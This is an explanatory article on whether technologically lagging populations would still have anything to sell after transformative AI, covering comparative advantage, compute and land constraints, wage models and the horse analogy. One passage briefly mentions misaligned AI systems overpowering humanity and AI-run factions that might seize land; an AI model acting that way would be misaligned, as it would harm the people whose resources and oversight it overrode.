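# Economic value of less advanced populations and conflict over resources after transformative AI

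## What the two questions ask

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Economists and AI researchers ask whether people and countries that lag in technology would still have anything the leaders would pay for. They also ask whether the leaders might fight each other over the energy and matter of the solar system once they had the industry to use it. Both questions involve scarce resources. A poor country's land and sunlight may be the best things it has to sell, and a stronger neighbour may want to take them for the same reason.

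### Transformative AI, and how near it was in late 2026

Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" while choosing causes for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) uses the term for AI that brings on a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Its more detailed definition gives several ways to qualify. AI might do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then transforms the economy. It might take the form of surveillance or autonomous weapons powerful enough to cause the transition on their own. Or it might perform, without human help and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. The AI need not be conscious, and it could lack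 many human abilities.

Muehlhauser (2019) writes in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it, so the comparison with the industrial revolution needs explaining. An essay on wages by the research group Epoch AI recounts that, for thousands of years before the industrial revolution, population growth offset the gains from better technology and kept most people in extreme poverty. Afterwards, innovation outpaced population growth, and living standards made lasting gains for the first time.

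Arguments about trade and wages usually assume something stronger than Karnofsky's minimum. Epoch AI's essay concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical work and any new jobs created in the future. The conclusions depend heavily on whether AI can do all of the work or only much of it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and output grows by 15 percent a year. Pay in management, professional, sales and office jobs ends up 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other jobs, such as construction and electrical work, ends up 34 percent higher. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so displaced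 office workers can still move into other jobs, even if many spend a long time looking. If AI could replace workers in every task, they would not have those jobs to move into.

In early December 2026 AI had not yet transformed the economy, though it could already do things that almost no human can. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A day later, users of the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). AI did less well at office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models their own organisation's regular tasks, and the best model met 65 percent of the standards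 for human staff, a failing result. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best model completed 15.8 percent of a set of freelance projects, up from 2.5 percent when the test came out. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found only small effects on jobs and productivity so far, and thought most of the transition was probably still to come.

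### Who lags, and behind whom

A lagging population is a country, community or group of humans that lacks the most advanced AI and the industry that develops with it. An advanced faction is a state, bloc, company or AI-run group that is at the technological frontier and can act as one party. It must be able to act as one party because only a party that can reach a decision and carry it out can sign a treaty or start a war. Three hundred competing AI companies are therefore not an advanced faction, regardless of their combined wealth.

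Whether humans or AIs command a faction is a separate question. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, distinguishes AI takeover, in which misaligned systems overpower humanity, from a human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. A lagging country might hope for more sympathy from human rulers, but it would have the same land and workforce to bargain with in either case.

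Countries without frontier AI are the most familiar kind of lagging population. They have governments, territory and often armies, and they can catch up. The technology may reach them through sale, copying or theft, which economists call diffusion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across borders. These measures would narrow the gap between countries but do less for people who live on wages. If a country deploys AI equivalent to ten million workers, it may catch up with the leaders, but its citizens would then compete with that AI for work.

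If AI systems came to run factions of their own, humanity as a whole would lag behind them. Buying the technology would not close that gap, because people would still tire, forget and lose concentration. Epoch AI argues that an AI without those limits would get more done even on hardware no more energy-efficient than a brain. A country that falls behind today can sell holidays and handicrafts to people in richer countries. Humanity would have no richer people to sell to, and AI-run factions might not want these things.

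Some communities may decline the technology, much as the Amish now decline a good deal of modern machinery. Its spread would not help them, but they may need very little from outside, and a collapse of wages elsewhere might not affect them if they grow their own food. They would still need land, and if land became very expensive, a community that owns its farms might struggle to pay property taxes, while one that leases them might lose them when the lease runs out.

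### What a population can sell

After transformative AI, a population could still earn income from its labour, land, minerals and capital, and from goods that buyers want because humans made them.

Most people today depend on income from labour. Korinek and colleagues put labour's share of US income at 60 percent, falling to 45 percent by 2030 in their extreme scenario. How much an employer will pay for labour depends on its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input. In a bakery with a single oven, for example, one baker might make 100 loaves a day, two might make 160, and three only 180, because they have to wait for the oven. The third baker's marginal product is 20 loaves. In a competitive market, all three, if equally skilled, earn about what 20 loaves bring in after the cost of flour, because the owner would lose money by paying more than that to keep the third.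 Their pay is low because there are now more bakers per oven, not because they bake any worse than before. An AI that can do any job makes every kind of worker plentiful in the same way.

The subsistence wage is the lowest wage that buys what a person needs to stay alive. If the cheapest food, fuel and shelter in a town come to $12 a day, then $12 is the subsistence wage there, and someone who earns $9 has a job but cannot live on it. Asking whether there will be jobs after AI is therefore of limited use, since, as Epoch AI points out, anyone can find work by accepting a low enough wage, or none. In an economy of humans alone, hunger eventually stops pay from falling further, because starving workers leave the labour market and the scarcity of those who remain pushes pay back up. If machines take the place of the workers who leave, labour does not become scarce and pay does not recover in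 this way.

Landowners, by contrast, can collect rent, which in economics means income from owning something whose supply nobody can increase. For example, the owner of a small car park beside a football stadium can charge $40 a space on match days, although the tarmac cost no more than tarmac anywhere else, because nobody can create more land beside the gate. (The monthly rent on a flat is only partly rent in this sense, because some of it pays for the building, and builders can put up more of those.) Mineral deposits also earn rent. Epoch AI expects land and energy to be the tightest constraints on a very advanced economy, and if so, the forces that push wages down would push rents up. Higher rents would benefit a country with large deserts or ore deposits, but not a person who owns nothing.

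Capital means machines, buildings and software, and the shares and bonds that give people a claim on what these earn. A lagging population could own part of the AI industry without running any of it, just as a pension fund can hold shares in another country's factories. Unlike land, capital can be produced. Korinek and colleagues expect AI to raise the return on capital in the years to 2030, while the economy is slow to add machines. In standard models, investors eventually build enough to bring the return back to its usual level. A stake in a fast-growing industry may still be worth a great deal, but mainly because the industry is growing.

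Some goods and services sell because a human provides them, such as a hand-thrown bowl, a live concert or the counsel of a priest. Machines can't compete for these sales, however skilful they are. Epoch AI lists this preference for human work among the things that could keep wages up, along with laws that shield workers from competition and, for a time, people's reluctance to let AI systems govern or manage. All of these depend on people who have money and care whether humans do the work. Villagers who buy only each other's bowls earn nothing from outside to pay for energy or medicine.

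### Value in exchange, welfare and moral worth

On this subject, "value" means exchange value, which is what somebody else will give for a thing. It is a poor guide to how well people live. Many pensioners have no labour that an employer would pay for, yet live comfortably on savings and state benefits. Epoch AI makes the same point about everyone. In its essay, it expects wages to fall below subsistence in the long run but is broadly optimistic about human welfare, because investments, government payments and charity could support people whose work earns next to nothing. Conversely, a country may have ore worth billions while a small ruling circle keeps the proceeds and everyone else stays poor.

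Moral worth is even more distinct from economic value. A newborn has nothing to sell, but hardly anyone thinks a newborn matters less than an electrician. The claim that a population may have no economic value to an advanced faction is only a prediction of what the faction would pay, and it doesn't settle what the faction owes that population.

The distinction does raise a practical worry. People receive wages because an employer needs their work, dividends because a legal system upholds their claim, and benefits because a government keeps choosing to pay. Korinek and colleagues write that if AI raises output greatly while displacing work, the mechanisms through which people receive resources may have to change. People would then depend on whoever designs and maintains the new mechanisms.

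### Where the questions meet

Trade becomes a matter of security through opportunity cost, which is what an owner gives up by not putting a thing to its best alternative use. If a couple lets a nephew stay for free in a spare room that a lodger would rent for $600 a month, the opportunity cost is that rent. Living people have an opportunity cost too, because they take up land and sunlight that could be used for something else. Epoch AI describes an extreme version, in which most of what makes up land could go into running computers. A large enough population of AIs would then bid up the price of land until an ordinary person's wages no longer bought enough food.

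Suppose a farming village earns $1 million a year from its work, but its fields would bring in $5 million a year as a site for solar panels and computers. Comparative advantage, the ability to make a good at a lower opportunity cost than a trading partner, may well leave the villagers something to sell, but it will not raise the value of their work to $5 million. If they own the fields and courts enforce their title, they can lease the land and live on five times their old income. If they are tenants, the landlord can lawfully evict them. If no court will protect them, a stronger neighbour can seize a site worth $5 million a year and lose only what it used to gain from trading with them. When their work was worth more than their land, even a selfish neighbour had a reason to leave them there.

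Once a population's labour is worth less than the resources it occupies, its safety depends on law, goodwill or strength. The population is strong enough if an attacker would lose more than it gained by seizing those resources, even if the population could not win a war. Epoch AI concedes that humans might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that AI could then leave them worse off because they could not fall back on wages.

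Each of these protections depends partly on how the leaders settle their rivalry with one another. Property law between nations holds only if the strongest parties respect it, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats the legal framework for property claims beyond Earth as something still to build. Goodwill is easier for a faction that feels secure than for one in an arms race, where sparing a power station for someone else's benefit may put it behind a rival that did not do the same. Rivalry could make strength a better or a worse protection. Two rival leaders may compete for a small country's friendship or fight over its territory, whereas a single dominant leader has no need to court it and no rival to fight there. Access to space also matters to people who stay on Earth, because nearly all of the solar system's energy and matter lies elsewhere, and a leader with secure access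 to it would give up little by leaving the farms alone.

The speed of AI progress could make these problems harder to address. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, while human deliberation and political institutions kept close to their present pace. It also argues that some remedies, including agreements to share power afterwards, would be feasible only if people worked on them beforehand. A lagging population also has the most bargaining power in that earlier period, because those in the lead still need its workers.

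## What comparative advantage guarantees

Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. David Ricardo first formalised this result in 1817 (Econlib, 2026), and it is economists' standard reply to the fear that a lagging population will have nothing to sell. The result is correct, but it guarantees only that there is some gain to share, and that gain may be too small to live on.

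### Ricardo's theorem in carrots and bananas

*Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (Hendrickson, 2026) explains the theorem with two growers. In a season, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up only 2 carrots for each banana she grows, while Adam gives up 4. Betty therefore has a comparative advantage in bananas, and Adam has one in carrots.

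Any price between 2 and 4 carrots per banana leaves both better off. Below 2, Betty would do better to grow carrots herself, and above 4, Adam would do better to grow his own bananas. Suppose they settle on 3 carrots and Adam buys one banana.

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 carrots, 1 banana | 5 carrots, 1 banana |
| Betty | 2 carrots, 4 bananas | 3 carrots, 4 bananas |

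Each of them ends up with one extra carrot. Every banana they trade creates a gain of 2 carrots, which is the difference between their opportunity costs, and the price determines how they split it. At a price of 3.9 carrots, Betty would gain 1.9 carrots and Adam only 0.1.

Hendrickson then supposes that a new technology makes Adam ten times better at growing both crops. Adam can now grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas, more of either crop than Betty can. But he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana he grows, so he should keep growing carrots and Betty should keep growing bananas.

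### How much the weaker party gains

Suppose instead that Betty gets the technology, and it makes her a thousand times better at growing both crops. She can now grow 10,000 carrots or 5,000 bananas. She wants far more carrots than Adam's 8, so she grows most of her own, giving up half a banana for each, and will trade Adam up to half a banana for each of his. At best, he gets 4 bananas for his 8 carrots, twice as many as he could have grown. He would still get no more than 4 if she were a million times better. If he needs the equivalent of 6 bananas to survive the season, he starves even though he has a comparative advantage and someone willing to trade with him.

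People who rely on the theorem usually admit this. The Econlib essay concedes that comparative advantage does not determine how the parties divide the benefits, and Hendrickson grants that it would be little comfort if everyone lived at subsistence.

Adam does much better if Betty's progress is uneven. If the technology makes her a thousand times better at growing bananas but only ten times better at growing carrots, she can grow 5,000 bananas or 100 carrots. She then gives up 50 bananas for each carrot she grows, so she would trade up to 400 bananas for Adam's 8 carrots, even though he is no better at growing them than before. The size of the leaders' advantage therefore matters less to a lagging population than whether that advantage is the same in everything.

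### When both parties need the same land

Ricardo's theorem compares trading with not trading, and it takes each party's land and tools as given. In the original example, Adam can grow only 8 carrots a season. If he rented his plot, he could pay at most 8 in rent, which would leave him nothing to eat. Trading with Betty would not help him pay more, because the bananas he buys are worth no more than the carrots he gives for them. If a machine could produce 20 carrots a season on the same plot after running costs, the owner would gain at least 12 by evicting Adam.

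The eviction is consistent with Ricardo's theory. Adam is still relatively better at growing carrots, and Betty would still buy them, but he no longer has anywhere to grow them. If machines can farm every plot as well as this one, he has no cheaper plot to move to. Like the tenants in the farming village, he can lose his plot without anyone breaking the law.

### Smith's argument from scarce computing power

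The best-known attempt to apply Ricardo's reasoning to very advanced AI is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024). Smith accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs because computing power, or compute, is limited, and AI needs it while human workers do not.

In his example, a gigaflop of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment, and a human doctor can produce $200. The same gigaflop could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. Anyone who used it to see the patient would give up $1,000, so the human doctor gets the appointment even though the AI would produce five times as much value there.

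Hendrickson's general rule is that a worker should do a task *j* whenever *w/L(j) < c/A(j)*, where *w* is the wage, *L(j)* is the worker's output at that task, *c* is the price of a unit of compute, and *A(j)* is what AI can produce with that unit. Each side is the cost of one unit of output, so the rule is to hire whichever is cheaper. This caps the wage at *c × L(j)/A(j)*. In Smith's example, the doctor can charge no more than a fifth of the price of a gigaflop. At $2,000 a gigaflop, the cap is $400, which is more than her appointment is worth, so the AI can't undercut her, but at $50 a gigaflop, the cap falls to $10.

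The doctor's pay depends on whether compute stays expensive as AI improves. Smith thinks it would, no matter how much people build, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI. Hendrickson adds that every new AI agent needs compute, which raises the price of compute relative to wages. But a high price gives companies a reason to build more. If they can add another gigaflop for $50, they will keep adding more until the best remaining use earns about $50. The doctor may still have a comparative advantage at that point, but she earns $10 an hour.

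Steve Newman, a blogger on AI, emailed Smith about this problem in March 2024. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman asked why a ruler who cared only about material wealth would feed and house inefficient workers when the same resources could go into chip factories, solar panels and mining robots. Smith replied that comparative advantage needs a constraint that applies to one producer and not the other, and that whether AI would face one in the long run depends on technology. Smith had earlier pointed to Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman answered that the world could keep building factories, older-generation ones if necessary, and Smith agreed.

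By the end they agreed that comparative advantage should leave plenty of work for people if nature limits how efficiently resources can be turned into more AI, or if the law limits how much energy data centres use. Without either limit, they thought governments could still share out the wealth, for instance by nationalising natural resources, so that people would not need jobs. If none of this happened, many people could become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills across the board. Newman did not expect any serious natural limit.

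The Econlib essay compares the spacing of transistor gates on current chips, about 48 nanometres, with the width of a carbon atom, about 0.34 nanometres, and concludes that chips can become only about 140 times denser. But that figure is a ratio of lengths, and chips have two dimensions, so the same reasoning would allow them to become about 20,000 times denser. A limit on how small transistors can be also does not limit how many chips people make.

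*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) offers a more promising argument. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find effortless, such as seeing and moving about, often need far more computation than things they find hard, such as mathematics. The paper adds this difference to a growth model and finds that if total compute is bounded, people can continue doing some essential physical tasks indefinitely and keep a positive share of income. This is the case of Betty's uneven progress, and it gives a reason to expect human work to last longest in physical jobs. But for the result to be permanent, there must be either the limit on compute that Newman doubted or physical tasks that no amount of compute can automate.

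### Smith's condition: energy and land

Smith qualified his argument in 2024. Compute constrains only AI, but AI and people both need energy. If AI became so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy, people might be unable to afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. Like Adam, they would be outbid for something they cannot do without. Smith gives two precedents. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which has sometimes left nearby households short, and historians think that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. In both cases, he writes, markets sent local resources to rich people far away.

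Smith expected governments to prevent this by taxing AI's owners or restricting its use of resources. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (2024), Newman objected that this is a different argument, because people's survival would then depend on politics rather than economics. Smith has since moved in that direction. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he wrote in a new preface that the real danger was AI taking too much land and energy, and that readers could take the essay as a case for some limit on data centres.

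A limit of this kind protects people in the country that passes it. A lagging country can restrict data centres within its borders, but it buys fuel and fertiliser on world markets, where it would be bidding against data centre operators in other countries. It would depend on foreign governments, which its citizens cannot vote out, to restrict those operators.

So far there is little sign of people being priced out. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that American data centres made household electricity slightly cheaper between 2015 and 2024. Companies may build data centres where power is already cheap, which would hide any price increase they cause. The researchers accounted for this by using the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947, because data centres need fibre-optic cables, which mostly follow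 those roads. They found that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered household prices by about 3.5 percent, apparently because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more customers. They warn that this may not hold for much larger AI sites if turbines and transformers run short.

Forecasts of wholesale electricity prices, which respond more directly to shortages, are less reassuring. Quartz (2026) reported on a study in *Environmental Research Letters* projecting that data centres will raise American wholesale prices by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade. *AI for AI* (2026) calculates that data-centre growth in Texas would roughly double the average wholesale price within ten years if nobody built new supply. In its model, investors also have a reason to hold back, because each new power plant lowers the price they earn on the plants they already own. Data-centre companies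 are also far outbidding home builders for land in many American markets, according to Pro Builder's *How Data Centers Are Impacting Housing Supply* (2026).

None of this is close to making food unaffordable. But AI companies and households are already bidding for the same inputs, so Smith's condition will not hold automatically.

### The comparison with horses

Horses kept a comparative advantage in something after the engine arrived, but most of them lost their work. The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, but by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms, according to the economist Brian Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (2026). Smith points out that feed became cheaper over this period. But urban land for stables and the human time needed to look after the animals became scarce. If a horse earned $2 a day by pulling a cart and cost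 $3 a day to keep, its owner would get rid of it, whatever its comparative advantage.

The comparison with horses holds for people to that extent, because wages can also fall below subsistence. It also gives us reason not to take much comfort from current employment. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, notes that the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs is close to its record, and that software developers make up a growing part of the workforce. But the number of horses in America also rose for eighty years, throughout the expansion of the railways, and fell only when a machine could do nearly everything a horse did.

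In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) gives three reasons why people might fare better than horses did. He first argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, better by about the same factor at every job, whereas AI's lead over people varies a great deal from task to task. However, early tractors could plough but were little use for cultivating between rows of growing crops, so horses kept that work until manufacturers designed tractors that could do it. AI's uneven lead would likewise help people only while it stays uneven, and Tabarrok says he would worry if robotics advanced quickly while AI's intelligence stagnated.

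His second reason is that people can use new tools. Food prices have fallen sharply, but farmers still make a living because each of them produces so much more, and a horse cannot drive a tractor. People keep this advantage over horses as long as a person with a machine produces enough more than the machine alone to cover the person's wages. A farmer would lose it to an AI that could drive the tractor as well as the farmer does.

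Tabarrok's third reason is that people, unlike horses, own the AI and will spend part of the proceeds on things that other people make. But he treats humanity as one group here. A country whose citizens hold no shares in the AI industry would benefit in this way only if foreigners spend some of their gains on what it sells.

Albrecht argues that human work would become worthless only if every product anyone buys contained no human labour at any stage of its supply chain. If AI took over activities that account for 85 percent of spending, and labour made up at least 30 percent of the cost of the rest, workers would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent, of all spending. He acknowledges a counter-argument from the economist Philip Trammell, who expects AI to invent so many new goods that human-made ones gradually become a smaller share of spending, much as original Coca-Cola's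 share of the soda market fell from 50 percent to below 20 percent as other drinks appeared. In reply, Albrecht cites experiments in which being the only owner of an artwork raised its value by 44 percent if a human had made it and by 21 percent if AI had.

Pay has to cover upkeep, however, not just stay above zero. Demand for horses never fell to zero. Millions were still on farms in 1960, and people keep them for racing and riding today. Labour now receives about 60 percent of American income. If its share fell to 4.5 percent, the economy would have to be more than thirteen times as large for total pay to match today's, and that pay would buy as much only if food and land had not risen in price. Much of the work that Albrecht expects to last, such as elder care, surgery and live performance, has to be done where the customer is, so people in lagging countries would also need to emigrate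 or attract rich visitors.

### The cost of dealing with people

Ricardo's theorem also assumes that there are no transaction costs. In the case where Betty is a thousand times better at both crops, Adam's 8 carrots save her the time she would need to grow 4 bananas, while he could have used his time to grow 2 bananas. Their combined gain from trade is therefore 2 bananas. If her season has 1,000 working hours, she can grow 2 bananas in 24 minutes. If she needs longer than that to find Adam, agree on a price and check his carrots, they would be better off not trading. Before she had the technology, 2 bananas took her 400 hours to grow, so a trade could take much longer to arrange and still be worthwhile. The possible gain depends on what Adam can produce and stays the same as Betty's technology improves, while an hour of her time becomes more valuable.

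Newman objects that, for many jobs, an AI could finish the work in less time than it would take to explain it to a person. A partial answer is that the AI could write the instructions in a moment and do something else while the person read them. But it would still have to check the result and deal with mistakes.

Mistakes matter more when the work involves something valuable. Smith counts five appointments with a human doctor as worth one with the AI, but nobody would accept five mediocre operations in place of one good one. Newman's examples are surgery and driving a delivery van. If AI drivers are much safer, a human driver who works for free may still cost too much because of crashes.

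Handing work back and forth also adds to its cost. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a series of steps and proves that AI may end up doing a step at which a human has the comparative advantage, however large, because of the steps on either side of it. Suppose an AI reads a set of contracts, picks out the risky clauses and drafts replacements. A lawyer might be better at picking out the clauses, but she would first have to review what the AI had read and then pass her choices back in a form it could use. It may be cheaper to let the AI do all three steps.

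Such costs also keep some people in work for now. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) argues that many routine office jobs survive because of personal connections and because companies are hard to reorganise. It expects the difficulty of reorganising to become a weaker protection.

Some of the things that a lagging population might sell take more work to buy than others. A company that hires a thousand foreign workers for custom jobs has to brief each one and check what they produce, while buying a shipload of copper ore takes one contract and laboratory tests on a few samples.

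## Human wages when machines can do all work

If a company can rent a machine for $2 an hour, and the machine does as much in that hour as a person does in ten, the company will pay a person at most 20 cents an hour for the same work. Cheap machine work also makes many goods cheaper, so whether anyone could live on 20 cents depends on what it buys. Comparative advantage implies that both sides gain something from trade, but not that workers earn enough to live on. To estimate wages, economists have to model the whole economy, and their answers depend largely on whether production needs anything scarce besides people and computers.

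### Pay tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) assumes that some finite amount of computing can do any kind of work, and that the world's supply of computing keeps growing without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy that runs the machinery as part of the computing.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work that a growing economy needs more and more of, such as producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. If the amount of this work stopped growing, either output would stop growing too or the value of each extra hour would rise without limit. Supplementary work is work that people value but growth does not depend on. His examples include crafts, hospitality, design and possibly his own job as an academic economist.

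In the long run, computers do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Suppose instead that AI produced all the energy and people made all the deliveries. Energy would grow with the supply of computing while deliveries stayed constant, so another power station would soon be worth very little. Moving some computing into deliveries would then raise output, even if AI had a comparative disadvantage there. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which, as Restrepo points out, never required both sides to specialise. When one country is far larger than the other, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative price. For the same reason, the vastly improved Betty grew most of her own carrots.

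A person who does bottleneck work saves the computing that would otherwise have done it, and that saving sets the wage:

*W = p × u*

Here *p* is the price of a unit of computing, and *u* is the number of units it takes to replace an hour of the person's work. People who can do several kinds of work earn most from the kind that takes the most computing to replace. If it took one unit to replace an hour of a nurse's record-keeping and 50 to replace an hour of lifting and washing patients, she would earn 50 times as much per hour for the lifting and washing. Supplementary work that only people do pays less than this formula gives, because employers would switch to machines if the wage were higher.

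Once computers can do all the bottleneck work in this model, doubling their number roughly doubles output. Each unit of computing remains as useful as the last, so adding more does not push *p* down to zero. Wages therefore level off while the economy keeps growing. The table shows this for 100 workers, where one unit of computing replaces one worker and produces $30 an hour.

| Units of computing | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Labour's share of income |
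|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $6,000 | $30 | 50% |
| 900 | $30,000 | $30 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $300,000 | $30 | 1% |

In Restrepo's scenario, nobody's pay falls, but almost all income goes to whoever owns the computers. He cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. With that much computing power, the work of eight billion people would contribute less than a trillionth of a trillionth of output. If half of humanity stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in that future output would barely change.

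Wages can keep rising in this model if AI also does research, because better technology makes an hour of human work more productive too. Restrepo's equations give wage growth of 10 percent a year and output growth of 30 percent if computing grows at 20 percent a year, under a mid-range assumption about how fast new ideas get harder to find. Because output would grow faster than wages, labour's share of output would halve about every three and a half years.

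### Why total pay might not fall

Restrepo also proves that, under his assumptions, workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If a representative 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce as much as they did before AI, because in his model they need only one another's skills to produce. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible because a competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources.

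The same reasoning explains how someone might live on 20 cents an hour. If every kind of work costs 20 cents an hour, a table that takes a carpenter five hours to make costs $1, and the carpenter can still buy one with five hours' pay. But if the table also needs timber grown on land that somebody else wants for solar panels, the price of the timber does not fall with wages, so five hours' pay is no longer enough to buy the table.

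Restrepo accepts this limit. If production needs land or some other finite resource, people in the zone would have to compete for it with the AI economy, and the proof fails. He expects the damage to be modest because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the total of wages and income from scarce resources would still rise, which helps workers who own some of those resources.

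In *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident. They name rare earth minerals as a resource that could limit growth however capable AI becomes. They also object that he compares full automation with an economy that has none. Machines already do many of the tedious parts of workers' jobs, and it is unclear whether going from there to full automation would help workers. Automation tends to lower wages when it takes over the tasks that require the most expertise. Even if Restrepo's result holds for workers as a whole, some could lose a great deal while others gain.

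### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Land is central to the most pessimistic forecast. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which is Epoch AI's essay on wages, treats AI systems as additional workers. He uses a standard formula for output:

*Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ*

*L* is labour, *K* is capital and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a* and *b* measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. The wage equals labour's marginal product, *aA Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ*. Because *a* is less than 1, the wage falls as *L* grows, just as each new baker added less bread when the bakery had only one oven.

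With *a* at 0.6, a thousandfold increase in the effective workforce cuts the wage to 1,000⁻⁰·⁴, or about 6 percent, of its previous level if nothing else changes. Technology would have to become about sixteen times as productive to offset this. That would require productivity growth of about 15 percent a year if the AI workers arrived over 20 years, or less than 3 percent a year if they arrived over a century.

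But AI workers would also build factories and machines. If capital grew as fast as labour and nothing else were scarce, wages would not fall. Barnett thinks capital could lag behind for a time, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take enormous amounts of planning and permitting. In the long run he worries more about land, which investment cannot increase. The last two rows of this table give land an exponent of 0.1 and reduce capital's exponent from 0.4 to 0.3.

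| What grows | Wage compared with before | Rise in productivity that would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour 1,000-fold, capital fixed | 6% | 16-fold |
| Labour and capital 1,000-fold, no land needed | 100% | None |
| Labour and capital 1,000-fold, land fixed | 50% | 2-fold |
| Labour and capital 1,000,000-fold, land fixed | 25% | 4-fold |

If wages fell to a quarter of what they were, someone earning $200 a day would earn $50, still well above the $12 subsistence wage in the earlier example. Someone earning $30 a day would earn $7.50, which is below it. If wages fell by the same proportion everywhere, people in poor countries would be the first unable to live on them. Food might also become more expensive, since growing it takes more land than making most other things.

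Improving technology can keep wages up. Barnett thinks it could do so for many years after AI is in wide use, but not forever. Even 1 percent annual productivity growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, each additional AI worker lowers wages, which can fall below what humans need to live.

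Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. He offers these figures as guesses, and they don't follow from his model. The calculation about 30,000 years shows that productivity growth must end at some point, but not that it will end within a century. Wages could still matter in a society that has discovered nearly everything there is to discover, because even though that society would be immensely rich, a person with only their labour to sell might own none of the wealth.

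One reader made a similar argument about energy in a comment on Tabarrok's essay about horses. A person needs about 100 watts to stay alive. If an AI could do better work on 10 watts, the person's work would be worth at most a tenth of the energy they need to live. This argument is decisive only if people and AIs draw on the same limited supply of energy. Where there is unused sunlight and soil, people can feed themselves however little energy an AI needs.

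### Which assumptions make wages fall

Barnett counts AI as labour, but it might make more sense to count it as capital, like earlier machines. More capital raises wages in his formula, and it has generally done so since the industrial revolution. Power looms replaced hand weavers, but the mills needed people to run the looms, cheaper cloth sold in larger quantities, and new industries created other jobs. AI could likewise turn engineers into managers of AI teams and allow far more people to start companies. But this would support wages only if those managers stayed necessary. A loom that could run itself, repair itself and decide what to weave would not need a weaver, whether the formula counted it as labour or capital.

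Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, argues that adding many workers need not lower wages, because the world's population has grown about eightfold since 1800 while wages have risen enormously. In his later essay, he explains that technology and capital grew faster than the workforce, and Barnett agrees that this could happen again for a time. But by Barnett's formula, productivity has to rise only 2.3-fold to offset an eightfold increase in labour, and the world had two centuries to achieve that.

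Tabarrok's main objection to Barnett is that AI is an imperfect substitute for people, because it outperforms them by more in some tasks than in others. University graduates are similarly imperfect substitutes for workers without degrees. With AI, people can therefore specialise, and a larger AI workforce makes them more productive. Tabarrok concedes that their pay could still fall, because the price of what they make might drop too far for their higher output to make up for it. For example, a translator who translates three times as many pages earns 70 percent less if AI has cut the price per page by 90 percent.

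The economist Philip Trammell shows in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that full automation could raise or lower wages, depending on the assumptions. Wages reliably fall if robots are perfect substitutes for people and natural resources are scarce. They rise if robots are imperfect substitutes, resources are not scarce and all capital is alike. Trammell thinks scarce resources matter little under conditions close to today's, because only a small share of output goes to pay for them. Barnett's long-run mechanism would therefore be weak at first but grow stronger as the AI economy filled the available land.

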